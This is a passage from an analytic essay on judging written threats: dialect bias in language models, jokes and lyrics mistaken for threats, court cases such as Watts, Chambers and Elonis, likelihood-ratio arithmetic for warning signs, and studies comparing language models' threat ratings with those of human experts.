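The effects are smaller than these figures suggest. A word whose probability rises by 47% may still be very unlikely, and the study did not ask the models to accept or reject anyone. The researchers also measured how much the probabilities changed when the text said that a person liked red or blue. Dialect changed them 1.03 to 1.51 times as much, so in some settings it had barely more effect than a favourite colour. Pidgin also raised the probabilities of some opposites together, such as "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate, which suggests that the effect was partly due to the text being unfamiliar to the models.

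Abdullah and Orji argue that the pattern matters more than the size, since the negative words formed different clusters for each dialect and most of the models agreed. They also report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a dialect was for the models to predict and how many negative associations it attracted. The link is plausible, but the correlation has only four data points, one for each dialect. Nigerian Standard English, the easiest of the four to predict, attracted fewer negative words than SAE.

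Hofmann's imaginary trials also come close to threat assessment, because they ended in a verdict about a person. But a conviction concerns what the defendant has already done and a sentence concerns what they deserve, whereas a threat assessor has to judge what someone will do next. In Törnberg's study, Llama 4 Maverick associated 22% of the AAE self-introductions with prison and none of the SAE ones. That result is alarming, but it comes from a single model and isn't a prediction of violence either.

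Dialect bias can affect an assessment even if the final judge is fair. Suppose a school's software screens 1,000 harmless but frustrated messages in each dialect and sends only those it classifies as angry to the threat assessment team. If it sends 500 of the SAE messages, Törnberg's average gap implies that it will send about 650 of the AAE ones. The team may clear every student, but 150 more speakers of AAE than of SAE will have had to explain themselves. In Florida, where schools already referred Black students disproportionately often, such a filter could widen that disparity.

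## Jokes, satire, exaggeration and lyrics

The fish message is an exaggeration. The table defines exaggeration and three other ways people write things they don't literally mean. Each can make a harmless person look violent.

| Form | How the words differ from what the speaker means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | The speaker means something of the same kind, but much weaker | "I will fucking kill whoever microwaved fish again." |
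| Sarcasm | The speaker means roughly the opposite, usually as a criticism | "Yes, Daniel, I'm obviously planning a massacre over the stapler." |
| Satire | The speaker states something they don't believe, or borrows somebody else's voice, to ridicule a person or an idea | A mock memo: "Management will shoot anyone caught microwaving fish. Please bring your own blindfold." |
| Fiction | The words describe invented events or belong to an invented character, so the author isn't claiming that they are true | From a short story: "I waited by the side door until the accountant came out, and then I shot him." |

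A joke or a song can use any of these. An assessor can learn more about the author from some of them than from others. The writer of the fish message is annoyed, so the exaggeration reveals a real grievance, while the author of the short story may have no quarrel with any accountant. Songs are harder to interpret because a songwriter can mix memories with inventions without marking which is which.

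### What a quotation leaves out

Suppose the stapler remark was a reply to Daniel, who had just asked, "Should we be worried about you?" Colleagues saw the question and have heard the two tease each other for years. A chatbot that receives only the reply has none of this context and could mistake the joke for a real announcement of a massacre.

When someone copies out a single message, its audience and shared history are almost always lost, so a reader can't see who laughed or that the writer talks like this every week. Genre is often lost too, since a verse without its title, tune and singer can look like a diary entry. A condition, as in "if they ever promote me, I'll burn the place down", remains only if the person copies the whole sentence. Absurdity usually remains because it is in the words themselves, but a reader may need other facts to notice it.

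Genre helps readers interpret a text only if they know its conventions. *The Threatening Nature of “Rap” Music* (Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich, 2016) describes the obscenity trial of the rap group 2 Live Crew. The literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. testified that the group's songs were satire that exaggerated stereotypes about Black sexuality to criticise them. The jury acquitted the group.

### A protester and an airport

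Judges have had to weigh the same clues when deciding whether a supposed joke was a crime. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a remark that Watts, then 18, made at a rally in Washington in August 1966. He told a small group discussing police brutality that he had to report for an army medical examination and was not going. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he added, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L. B. J.", meaning President Johnson. An army investigator was listening. A jury convicted Watts of threatening the president, and an appeal court upheld the verdict two to one.

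The U.S. Supreme Court ordered an acquittal. It held that the government first had to prove a true threat, and that Watts's remark was political hyperbole because he made it during a political debate, it depended on a condition, and both he and the crowd had laughed. Earlier courts had been stricter. In 1918, one upheld a man's conviction under the same law for wishing that President Wilson were in hell and saying that "if I had the power I would put him there".

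The condition helped Watts because he had vowed it would never be met. "If you leave me, I'll kill you" is also conditional, but it makes a demand that the victim may well defy. An assessor should therefore ask whether the speaker expects the condition to be met.

*Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), an English High Court appeal, shows how much can depend on facts outside the message. In January 2010 Paul Chambers was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport in Doncaster to meet a woman he had got to know on Twitter. Nine days before the flight, bad weather closed the airport. Chambers tweeted to his 600 or so followers that it had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!" The deadline refers to his flight, but to a reader who doesn't know about the flight, it looks like the timetable for an attack.

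Nobody acted on the tweet for five days. Then an off-duty airport manager found it while searching Twitter for mentions of the airport. His superior judged the threat not credible, partly because Chambers had used his own name and was about to fly from there, but followed procedure and told the airport police. They only referred it to South Yorkshire Police, who arrested Chambers at work. An officer later recorded that there was no evidence of anything more than a foolish joke. Prosecutors still charged him with sending a menacing message. Magistrates convicted him, and the Crown Court upheld the conviction.

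The High Court overturned Chambers's conviction. The judges held that a message is menacing only if it would cause fear or apprehension in the people who receive it or might reasonably be expected to see it. If those people would brush it aside as a silly joke, it is not menacing. The judges noted that Chambers was cross because the airport was closed. He had not sent the tweet to anyone there, and hundreds of people had plenty of time to report him. The judges also thought that the language and punctuation did not fit a serious warning. This last clue is the weakest, because Hurt's blind test showed how easily even a specialist can misjudge a writer's seriousness from the wording.

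The other evidence could have misled a reader too. About two hours before the tweet, Chambers had told the woman that he "had decided to resort to terrorism" if something happened, apparently the airport closing. Nobody produced her replies in court. If someone pasted only his side of the conversation into a chatbot, it would look like proof of a plan.

The Crown Court had also treated the airport's decision to report the tweet as a sign of alarm, but the High Court pointed out that the staff were only doing their duty. The same mistake is possible wherever rules require people to pass alerts along, because a message that reaches the police this way can look as if several people found it frightening, even if none of them did.

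### Elonis's lyrics and Counterman's messages

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Elonis v. United States* (2015) is a much harder case. After his wife left him in 2010, taking their two children, Anthony Elonis began posting violent rap lyrics on Facebook under the name Tone Dougie. He said the lyrics were fictitious and that writing them was therapeutic.

One of Elonis's posts adapted a comedy sketch that he and his wife had once watched together. In the sketch, a comedian explains that it is illegal to say you want to kill the president, but legal to explain that it is illegal. Elonis replaced the president with his wife. His version named the best place from which to fire a mortar at her house and included a diagram. The details of the house were accurate. The sketch and his adaptation are close to a contrast pair because they share a style and a joke, but only the adaptation directs attention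 to a real woman's home.

Elonis's wife feared for her life, and a court granted her a protection order. He then asked in another post whether the order was thick enough to stop a bullet. Later posts described a school shooting and cutting the throat of an FBI agent who had visited him. A jury convicted Elonis on four of five counts, and the judge sentenced him to three years and eight months in prison.

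The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the convictions because of the jury instructions, without deciding whether the posts were threats. The trial judge had told jurors to convict if a reasonable person would foresee that readers would take the posts seriously. The justices held that this was not enough, because a crime normally requires a guilty state of mind. Proof that Elonis meant the posts as threats, or knew that readers would see them that way, would have been enough.

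At the Supreme Court hearing in *Elonis v. United States*, Chief Justice Roberts quoted a song in which Eminem seems to threaten to drown his wife, and asked whether it could lead to a prosecution. When the government's lawyer said no, Roberts asked, "Because Eminem said it instead of somebody else?" (Liptak, 2014, *New York Times*). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Elonis v. United States (2015)* quotes Justice Alito's view that people are unlikely to hear a real threat in songs performed for an audience or sold as recordings. Genre and audience are reasonable clues, but relying on them puts amateurs at a disadvantage. An unknown teenager who posts a violent verse has no albums to show that it is part of an act. According to Dunbar and colleagues, nearly all the American defendants whose lyrics prosecutors use against them are aspiring rappers.

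The justices had left open whether recklessness would be enough for a conviction, and they answered in a case that did not involve a joke. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Counterman v. Colorado (2023)* describes how Billy Counterman sent Facebook messages to the musician Coles Whalen over two years. She did not answer, and when she blocked him he opened new accounts. One message read "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you", and another told her to die. Howe reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man’s stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that Colorado convicted him of stalking and he was sentenced to four and a half years.

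The Supreme Court voted seven to two to throw out the conviction, because the Colorado courts had considered only how a reasonable person would see the messages. Prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. The state could still try to prove this. Justice Sotomayor thought the standard too low for threat cases in general, and worried that a high school student could go to prison for sending another student violent lyrics.

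Counterman's wording is milder than Elonis's, and in the sentence about "cyber life" he does not say that he will do anything. A threat assessor would be more concerned that he kept contacting a woman who had repeatedly blocked him, which looks like fixation.

### Punishing a statement and predicting an attack

These courts were deciding whether the state could punish someone for a statement. A threat assessor wants to know what the speaker will do, and a legal ruling seldom settles that, because the law can punish people who would never hurt anyone. In Elonis, the U.S. Supreme Court said that someone who receives an anonymous letter reading "I'm going to kill you" has received a threat, even if the writer wrongly believed it would be taken as a joke. The High Court likewise accepted that a caller can menace a telephone operator who doubts that the caller will act.

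The law can also leave dangerous people alone. The calm note about Daniel states no threat, so a law against threats might not cover it, however worrying its contents. Elonis and Counterman won because the lower courts had applied the wrong test, so their wins gave Elonis's wife and Whalen no reason to feel safe. If a chatbot tells a worried friend only that a message is protected speech, it hasn't addressed whether the sender might be dangerous.

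Legal tests also depend on someone's idea of how a reader would understand the words. *#I🔫U*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the Supreme Court has assumed that the justices, the original audience and later interpreters share one social, cultural and linguistic frame of reference. That assumption may have been reasonable enough for Watts, whose joke is easy to follow once someone explains the draft. It is a poor one when an outsider, whether a judge or a language model, reads a group chat between teenagers.

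### The same lyrics with another label

Experiments with song lyrics have measured how far assumptions about genre affect how readers interpret violent words. Dunbar and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which the psychologist Fried gave people in shopping malls and coffee houses a verse from "Bad Man's Blunder", a 1960 song by the folk group the Kingston Trio. The song's narrator shoots a deputy. Fried told some readers that the verse was rap and others that it was country. Those told it was rap judged it more harshly on every question, including how threatening it was.

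Dunbar and colleagues ran three similar experiments online. On a scale from 1 to 9, participants rated their agreement with 14 statements, such as "The lyrics are threatening" and "They should ban such songs entirely". The researchers combined the answers into a total negative score. In the third experiment, they also told participants that the songwriter was Black or white, and gave some of them no genre. The table shows the average scores. The first experiment's scores are calculated from the averages for the individual statements.

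| Experiment | Song | Participants | Rap label | Country label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Bad Man's Blunder" | 126 | 4.1 | 3.5 | Not tested |
| 2 | "A Boy Named Sue", by Johnny Cash | 231 | 4.7 | 4.2 | Not tested |
| 3 | "Bad Man's Blunder" | 314 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The rap label raised the total score every time, but only by 0.5 to 0.7 points, and the averages stayed below the neutral value of 5. The results are weaker evidence that the label makes lyrics seem more threatening, because only one of the five statements in the offensiveness scale was about threat, and the difference on that scale was statistically significant only in the third experiment.

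In the first two experiments, people were more likely to think that lyrics labelled "rap" described the songwriter's real experience and should be regulated. The effect on perceived truth did not appear in the third. Dunbar and colleagues suggest that mentioning race may have made participants wary of judging the songwriter. The songwriter's race made no detectable difference to the total score. Country lyrics scored about the same as unlabelled ones, so the gap seems to come from a poor opinion of rap rather than a good opinion of country.

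The effect on perceived truth would matter most to a threat assessor, because someone who takes a lyric for autobiography may also take it for a confession. Dunbar and colleagues describe the trial of Vonte Skinner for attempted murder, in which prosecutors presented 13 pages of his rap lyrics. The lyrics did not refer to the shooting, and it was not clear when he had written them. The jury convicted him, and he received a 30-year sentence. An appeal court decided that the trial judge should not have admitted the lyrics, but it left open the possibility of admitting lyrics whose specific details are strongly connected to the crime. Threat assessors could use a similar rule. A verse about shooting people is weak evidence of its author's plans, but one that gives a real person's address and working hours deserves attention.

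A label may have less effect when the words already sound like rap. Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Character judgements of rap music fans*, described a young Black man to 504 people in Australia and the United States and showed them a crude, violent verse from his favourite song. They called the song rap, metal, pop or electronic dance music, or gave it no label. The label made no significant difference to how capable of murder people thought he was. But 81% of the participants who named a genre themselves called the verse rap, including 90% of those told it was pop.

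In an earlier experiment with 300 people, Putter and colleagues showed only some participants the verse and told only some that the fan, who could be a man or a woman, was on trial for murder. Participants rated how capable of murder the fan seemed on a six-point scale. The average was about 2.4 with neither piece of information, 3.3 with the verse alone, 3.5 with the accusation alone and 3.8 with both. Liking a violent song therefore raised the rating nearly as much as a murder charge did, even though the fan had not written the song.

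All these participants were people, and a language model might do better or worse. A model's training data probably includes famous songs and comedy sketches, so the model may recognise a quotation that a juror would take for a confession. It can't recognise an unknown teenager's verse this way. Models can also misread irony, as at least one did with the romantic line in the moderation study.

### When a joke might be cover

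Someone who intends violence can easily add "just kidding", and Robert Bowers was already planning his attack when he wrote the sarcastic post about HIAS. An assessor therefore can't clear people just because they seem to be joking. But the possibility that a joke hides real intent shouldn't alone count against anyone, because it applies equally to every joke.

Ignoring the violent claim makes it easier to see what else the message reveals about its author. Without it, Chambers's tweet shows only that he was annoyed about an airport closure, and Watts's remark shows only that he did not want to join the army. Elonis's version of the sketch still shows that he knew the layout of his wife's house and had thought about which field offered a clear line of sight and an easy escape. If the victim in the short story about the accountant were called Daniel and came out at ten past six, the story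 would need the same attention, because it would contain some of the same information as the calm note.

Evidence from outside the message can change the assessment much more. An assessor would want to know whether the author has a grievance against the person in the joke, has followed them, or has tried to get a weapon. The author's reaction to other people's fear also helps. Someone who was only joking has a good reason to stop once they learn the target is frightened, and may explain or apologise, as school teams expect with a transient threat. Elonis instead wrote a verse about the protection order.

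Still, the evidence about Elonis is mixed. The U.S. Supreme Court mentions no mortar or explosives apart from those in his posts, and he may have known the layout of the house without spying on anyone. The evidence justified protecting his wife and finding out whether he had weapons, but it was not enough to conclude that he would have attacked her.

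## When style is evidence of danger

A short argument supports setting abrasive style aside when judging whether someone is dangerous:

1. A feature of a person's writing should raise an assessor's estimate of the risk only if it is more common among dangerous people than among harmless people in the same situation.
2. Abrasive style mostly isn't.
3. So abrasive style mostly shouldn't raise the estimate.

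The rule about features almost follows from probability theory, but the claim about abrasive style is empirical, and it looks false for at least one group of people.

### How much a clue should change a risk

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. In the Florida schools that Kerere and colleagues studied, an attack followed 10.9% of threat assessments, so the odds were 10.9 to 89.1, or about 0.122. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a feature appears in the writing of dangerous people than in that of harmless people. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022), a report on the statistics of suspected medical misconduct, gives the rule that connects them:

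prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the assessor takes the feature into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose, to invent an example, that 30% of the students who go on to attack use a certain phrase in their threats, and so do 10% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 0.122 by 3 gives odds of 0.366, and dividing 0.366 by 1.366 gives a risk of about 27%. Among 1,000 students, about 33 of the 109 attackers and 89 of the 891 others would use the phrase, so 27% of the 122 students who used it would attack. If 20% of both groups used the phrase, the ratio would be 1 and the risk would stay at 10.9%. A ratio of one half would lower the risk to just under 6%.

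The words "in the same situation" matter because a badly chosen comparison can make almost anything look like a warning sign, or hide a real one. Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, surveyed 2,108 members of the public about experiences and behaviour that researchers had already recorded for 125 lone-actor terrorists. The public reported stressful situations more often than the terrorists' records did. Someone who had studied only terrorists could easily have taken stress for a warning sign. (The records may also have missed some of the terrorists' troubles, whereas the public could report their own.)

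The general public is the wrong comparison for someone who has already alarmed people. *Examining online indicators of extremism among violent and non-violent right-wing extremists* made a better comparison, between 49 violent and 50 non-violent users of the same extremist forum. A large proportion of posts in both groups attacked outsiders, so such posts probably do little to distinguish violent users from non-violent ones.

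### Whether rude writers are more dangerous

Most people who write abrasively are harmless. People often cite this to defend the claim about abrasive style, but it shows only that the risk is low. The same is true even of violent language. ISD's *Tick tock traitor*, a report on threats against American officials, estimates that social media users published at least 170,000 violent posts about 26 of them between October 2021 and September 2025. Hardly any can have led to an attack. Yet people who write such posts could be a hundred times as likely to attack as people who don't, and nearly all of them would still be harmless. To test the claim, we need to know how common the style is among people who go on to attack and among people who don't.

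James and colleagues' study of threats to public figures makes this possible, if we treat approaching the target as a rough proxy for danger. The table shows how many people used abusive language in their threats. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the paper's counts.

| People in the study | Abusive, among those who approached | Abusive, among those who didn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
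| Everyone | 17 of 40 | 27 of 86 | 1.4 |
| People with a grievance | 11 of 14 | 13 of 37 | 2.2 |
| People seeking a relationship | 4 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 0.5 |

Only the ratio for people with a grievance is clearly different from 1, and the data are compatible with values from about 1.3 to 3.7. Taken at face value, that ratio implies that abuse should raise the estimated chance of an approach from 27% to 46%, which is too large an increase to ignore. Among people seeking a relationship, abuse may slightly lower the chance. An assessor who used the ratio for everyone combined would therefore misjudge both groups.

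The writer's purpose also seems to matter. Emotive or highly charged language had a ratio of about 1.4 in the whole sample, which could easily be due to chance. When James and colleagues left out people whose threats were meant only to cause distress, the ratio rose to 1.8, and to 2.9 among the aggrieved. Heated language may therefore be more informative when the writer wants something other than to upset the reader. But the researchers made this comparison after seeing that people who only wanted to cause distress rarely approached. An assessor would also have to work out the writer's purpose first, often from the same heated message.

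Other studies suggest the opposite. The six that Meloy reviewed imply a likelihood ratio below 1 for hostile or abusive messages, and Hurt and Grant found more violent wording in pledges that nobody carried out. One of Meloy's six, *Threatening and otherwise inappropriate letters to members of the United States Congress* (1991), compared two groups of 43 writers, one that pursued a meeting and one that did not, and found threats less common in the first group. A study with equal-sized groups can still supply a likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends only on how common a feature is within each group.

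The evidence therefore supports the claim about abrasive style, provided the claim keeps the word "mostly" and makes a definite exception for aggrieved people who threaten someone. All of this evidence concerns people who had already worried somebody. Nobody seems to have measured the ratio for ordinary swearing in an office chat.

### What style adds to the other evidence

Assessors usually have other evidence about a person besides writing style. They are justified in setting style aside only if, among people for whom that other evidence is the same, the dangerous and the harmless are equally likely to write abrasively. Style then adds nothing to what the assessor already knows, even if it would be informative alone.

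The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 2,000 employees, half of whom are feuding with a colleague.

| Employees | Number | Dangerous | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feuding, swear | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| Feuding, don't swear | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Not feuding, swear | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Not feuding, don't swear | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| All who swear | 800 | 62 | 7.75% |
| All who don't swear | 1,200 | 48 | 4% |

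An assessor who knows only that someone swears is right to think them more dangerous than a colleague who doesn't swear, but only because feuding people swear more. Once the assessor learns whether the person is feuding, the swearing is no further evidence of danger.

In the study by James and colleagues, abuse still had a ratio of 2.2 among people who all had a grievance, so it remained informative even when the grievance was known. But the aggrieved people who approached their targets had also pestered them for longer, used more means of communication, and more often threatened a clearly defined action. The researchers tested each of these factors separately, so we don't know whether abuse would have helped an assessor who already knew the others.

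### Ten dangerous people among a million

Suppose a platform has a million users, ten of whom are dangerous. Its screening program catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everybody else. These numbers are invented, and they make the program look more accurate than a real one would be. Even so, it flags nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, so under 1% of the people it flags are dangerous.

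This program has a likelihood ratio of 900, because it flags 90% of dangerous people and 0.1% of harmless ones. In the study of adults who had made explicit threats, leakage was the most informative of the eight warning behaviours by this measure, and its ratio was only a little over 4. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the tools that American courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial at between 2 and 6. If 3% of defendants go on to be violent, a tool would need a ratio of about 32 for half its flags to be right. With ten dangerous people in a million, it would need a ratio of almost 100,000 for the same accuracy. Pollanen also proves that rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the ratio at each cut-off stays the same as long as the order of the scores does.

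The program could still be useful if trained staff read the 1,009 accounts before anyone else heard about them. If the platform reported all of them to the police, it would report about 110 harmless people for each dangerous one.

Now suppose that 100,000 of the users, including one of the ten dangerous people, write in AAE, and that the program mistakes features of the dialect for hostility. It therefore wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless AAE writers, twice the rate for everyone else, or 200 people instead of 100. AAE writers are a tenth of the users but 18% of the harmless people flagged. Flags on them are also less reliable: on average, about 1 in 220 would be correct, compared with 1 in 110 for other users, although dangerous people are equally common in both groups.

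A program that adds up many small signs could easily more than double its false-positive rate. Pollanen gives an invented example in which a tool counts ten risk markers, such as past arrests. Each marker appears in 15% of harmless people in one group and 35% in another, because the police watch the second group more closely. The false-positive rate is 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second. If 3% of each group is dangerous, 64% of flags are correct in the first group and 11% in the second. The effect is milder in real records from Florida, where Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants and 2.9 times the false-positive rate, though Pollanen does not claim that policing caused the whole difference. A program that counted habitual "be", missing copulas and slang as separate small signs of hostility would make the same kind of error.

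### When someone's manner changes

Style may be informative when it changes. An assessor learns more from furious messages sent by a colleague who has never sworn at anyone than from similar messages sent by someone who has always sworn. Comparing a person's writing with their own past writing also removes much of the problem with dialect, since a lifelong speaker of African American English is not changing their style by using it.

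People's use of function words, such as "I", "the" and "because", gives some reason to expect them to have a usual manner of writing. According to *Using Computerized Text Analysis to Assess Threatening Communications and Behavior* (Chung and Pennebaker, 2011), English has fewer than 200 common function words, but they make up over half of everyday speech. People use them consistently over time and across situations, and find them hard to control, so a shift might reveal something the writer would prefer to hide. That is a reason to look for changes, but it doesn't show that any particular change precedes violence.

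Harmless people's writing also changes, for instance when they are grieving or drunk, or start using a chatbot to tidy their messages. Like any other clue, a change is evidence of danger only if it is more common among dangerous people than harmless ones, and the little evidence available doesn't suggest that it is. James and colleagues recorded whether threats had become more intense, frequent, immediate or serious. The threats had escalated in 4 of the 40 cases (10%) where the person approached their target, and in 12 of the 86 (14%) where they didn't.

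A person may also go quiet before an attack. Meloy and Kupper (2025), in *Going Dark Redux*, studied the man who killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland in June 2018. The paper had published an accurate article about his conviction for harassment, and he had sued it for defamation. He posted 330 tweets in 2014, 126 in 2015 and nine in January 2016, when he lost his final appeal. He then stopped posting and spent the next two and a half years planning the attack, while people at the newspaper assumed he had moved on. A program that tracked hostile posts would have rated him as less dangerous during the years he was planning the attack.

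Most people who stop posting after losing a court case have presumably given up, and we can't tell how many from a case chosen because it ended in murder, so it would be a mistake to treat silence as a warning sign. Meloy was also an expert witness for the victims' families and earns money from the assessment checklist the study applies. A marked change is a good reason to ask what has happened in someone's life, and the answer will usually be more informative than the change itself.

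### Abuse fixed on one target

Abuse may also reveal fixation. The Capital Gazette attacker named his Twitter account after the journalist who had written about him, and wrote in his profile that he was "making corpses of corrupt careers and corporate entities". The violence in that phrase is metaphorical, and he sent no direct threat that could have led to a prosecution. But he sent hundreds of hostile messages to one newspaper, which is worrying.

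But their number and shared target would matter even if they were polite, as with the forty messages to Daniel. Four of the studies Meloy reviewed used statistics to predict who would approach a public figure, and classified 76% to 83% of cases correctly. The only predictor common to all four was repeated communication or contact with other public figures. Meloy sees this as a sign of the energy and fixation that precede an approach. Contacting several people may therefore be as significant as pursuing one.

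An assessor can measure persistence by counting the messages, noting how long they have continued and checking whether the writer has tried to get round a block. Abuse may first draw attention to the messages, and it can help show that the writer has a grievance.

### A weak clue and a life

Someone may object that when a life is at stake, an assessor should use every clue, however weak. This is right in principle, because using a clue can't make decisions worse on average if the assessor knows exactly how informative it is and weights it accordingly.

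A weak clue seldom changes what anyone should do. A ratio of 2.2 would raise the risk for one of the platform's million users from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 45,000. For a Florida student, a ratio of 1.2 would raise it from 10.9% to just under 13%, and the school would want to interview the student either way. Assessors also rarely know the ratio. For abuse, it may be above 1 for one kind of writer and below 1 for another, so giving the clue the wrong weight can be worse than ignoring it.

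If abuse raises the estimate of danger, its absence must lower it. Among the aggrieved people in James and colleagues' study, only 11% of those who had not used abuse in a threat approached, compared with 27% overall. An assessor who applied that result to the calm note about Daniel would find its politeness reassuring. The assessor could then miss a threat to Daniel's life, which is the kind of harm this objection is concerned about.

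Adding up many weak clues can also flag innocent people. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks 1,000 things about each person, each with a 0.5% chance of looking suspicious in someone innocent, and flags anyone with at least 15 matches. Although an innocent person matches only five on average, the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. The chance of matching 15 particular items is almost zero, but there are so many possible combinations of 15 that some people match one by chance.

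If innocent members of one group match each item 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, the same formula predicts that the system will flag about 8% of them, more than 300 times the rate at 0.5%. Pollanen's system counts every match equally. A better system would give weak clues less weight, but to set those weights, its designers would need to know how common each clue is among dangerous and harmless people in each group, and there is hardly any data on that.

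### Predictive but unfair

A likelihood ratio above 1 may not be a good enough reason to use a feature, though the argument so far has treated it as one. Kerere and colleagues found that after a threat assessment, the odds of an attack were 1.26 times as high for Black students as for a comparison group. If the risk were 10% for the comparison group, it would be about 12% for Black students. Few people would accept a threat assessment team taking a joke more seriously because a Black student had made it, even if this slightly improved the team's predictions.

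One reason is that about 88 in 100 of these Black students would not attack anyone, yet they would face extra suspicion because of what others had done and could do nothing to avoid it. The figures might also partly reflect which scuffles staff chose to record. The rule at the start of the argument allows for this objection, because a feature must be more common among dangerous people to count, but that alone isn't enough.

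This matters for dialect because AAE could have a ratio slightly above 1 in these schools simply because many of its speakers are Black. A program that learned to use this pattern would be judging students by race, even without seeing their race recorded, and better predictions would not justify that.

Leaving out a predictive feature can still harm people, and they may be classmates from the student's own group. The harm is greatest when an assessor has no other information, and it shrinks as they learn more. A school team can ask whether the student has a quarrel with someone, has made plans or can get a weapon. The answers are far more useful than knowing the student's race or dialect.

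The fairness objection is weaker for insults, because a student who calls a teacher a prick has chosen the word, while a student who writes "he be at the side door" is using the grammar they grew up with. The school can reasonably treat the insult as bad behaviour. To treat it as a sign of planned violence, the school needs evidence that students who insult teachers are more likely to attack them than equally angry students who don't.

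## Language models as threat assessors, in studies and in use

Researchers would need messages from many writers, and a record of what each writer did, to test whether a language model can recognise dangerous people. Hardly anyone has such data, so studies so far have compared models' answers with experts' judgements or with labels that people have given to texts. Chatbot companies and schools already use automated systems to pick out people whom staff may report to the police.

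### Six models and 245 officers

American schools receive about 100,000 threats a year, according to Riedman, in *Ep 59. Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, a podcast episode about Riedman's doctoral research. For that research, Riedman had six leading language models rate the severity of six invented scenarios that drew on 1,000 real threats. In an earlier study, 245 law enforcement officers had rated the same scenarios. The models' ratings were within one point of the officers' average, and the difference was not statistically significant.

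Riedman concludes that models can approximate the accuracy of human assessors, but the study measured only their agreement with officers. Because the scenarios were invented, there were no outcomes to check the models' or the officers' judgments against, and most of the officers may have overrated the same scenario. With only six scenarios, the study could also easily have missed a real difference, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that models and officers judge alike.

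The result about noise is more promising. Noise is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for unwanted differences between people who judge the same case, and the models' combined ratings varied less than the officers' did. A simple formula shows how noise adds to error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the judgements, measured by their standard deviation. Suppose officers rate a threat one point too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Their mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5. For models with the same bias and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 1.25. What happened to a student would then depend less on which officer took the call. But some of the reduction in Riedman's study may come from combining ratings, since averages over several officers would also vary less.

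Reducing noise in threat ratings doesn't remove bias. If a model overrates threats that contain swearing, every school that uses it will overrate the students who write them, some of whom might otherwise have been assessed by a more lenient officer. Comparing the model's ratings with officers' ratings wouldn't reveal this bias if the officers shared it.

Riedman suggests that models could work alongside human experts, or serve as the only assessor in rural and under-resourced schools that have no experts. The second suggestion goes too far. Under the Virginia guidelines, a team interviews people to work out whether a student meant a threat, and a model that reads a written summary can't do that. Somebody at the school would still have to talk to the student, and the model's rating would depend on that person's notes.

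### Eighteen items and one case

A model may be more useful for finding evidence in a long file than for rating danger. Acklin, Topping and colleagues tested this in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* with TRAP-18, a checklist for assessing people who might commit terrorism alone. Eight of its items are the warning behaviours, such as fixation and leakage. The other ten cover longer-standing circumstances, such as a personal grievance, a thwarted career or a history of criminal violence. An assessor marks each item as present, absent or unknown before forming an overall judgement.

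The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o a 2,850-word account of one real, anonymised case. In a preliminary trial, the model had got some of the checklist's items wrong, so they also gave it a 2,430-word guide. Two experts coded the same account, one in three hours and the other in two and a half, while the model took less than two minutes.

The model agreed with both experts on all eight warning behaviours, rating fixation, leakage and a direct threat as present and the other five as absent. There was more disagreement on the remaining ten items. The researchers reworded one of these, "failure to affiliate" with a group, for a second run because its negative wording seemed to confuse the model. In the table, a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

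| Coders compared | Items coded alike, out of 10 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 8 | 0.58 |
| First expert and model | 8 | 0.62 |
| Second expert and model | 6 | 0.23 |
| First expert and model, after rewording | 7 | 0.48 |
| Second expert and model, after rewording | 6 | 0.31 |
| Model before and after rewording | 7 | 0.42 |

In its first run, the model therefore matched the first expert about as well as the second expert did. But a single case is weak evidence of reliability, even where agreement was perfect. A model that agreed with experts on 90% of items in the long run would match them on all eight 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and one that agreed on 80% would do so 17% of the time.

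After the rewording, the model also changed its answers to two items whose wording had stayed the same. It now marked a history of criminal violence as present, although both experts and its own first run had marked it absent. Such a mistake could seriously harm someone, but it is easy to catch because a reader can look for the crime in the file. A rating of "high risk" alone gives the reader nothing specific to check. Van der Vegt and colleagues favour this kind of use, in which software finds information and a person decides what it means.

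The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Acklin and colleagues told the model to mark an item as absent if the evidence for it was unclear. "Planning: absent" may therefore mean only that nobody had looked for evidence of planning, but a hurried reader could find it reassuring.

The study measured agreement with two experts, not whether the person in the file became violent. One of those experts conceived the study, and Meloy, another of its authors, owns TRAP-18 and earns money from it.

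### Ninety-three threats

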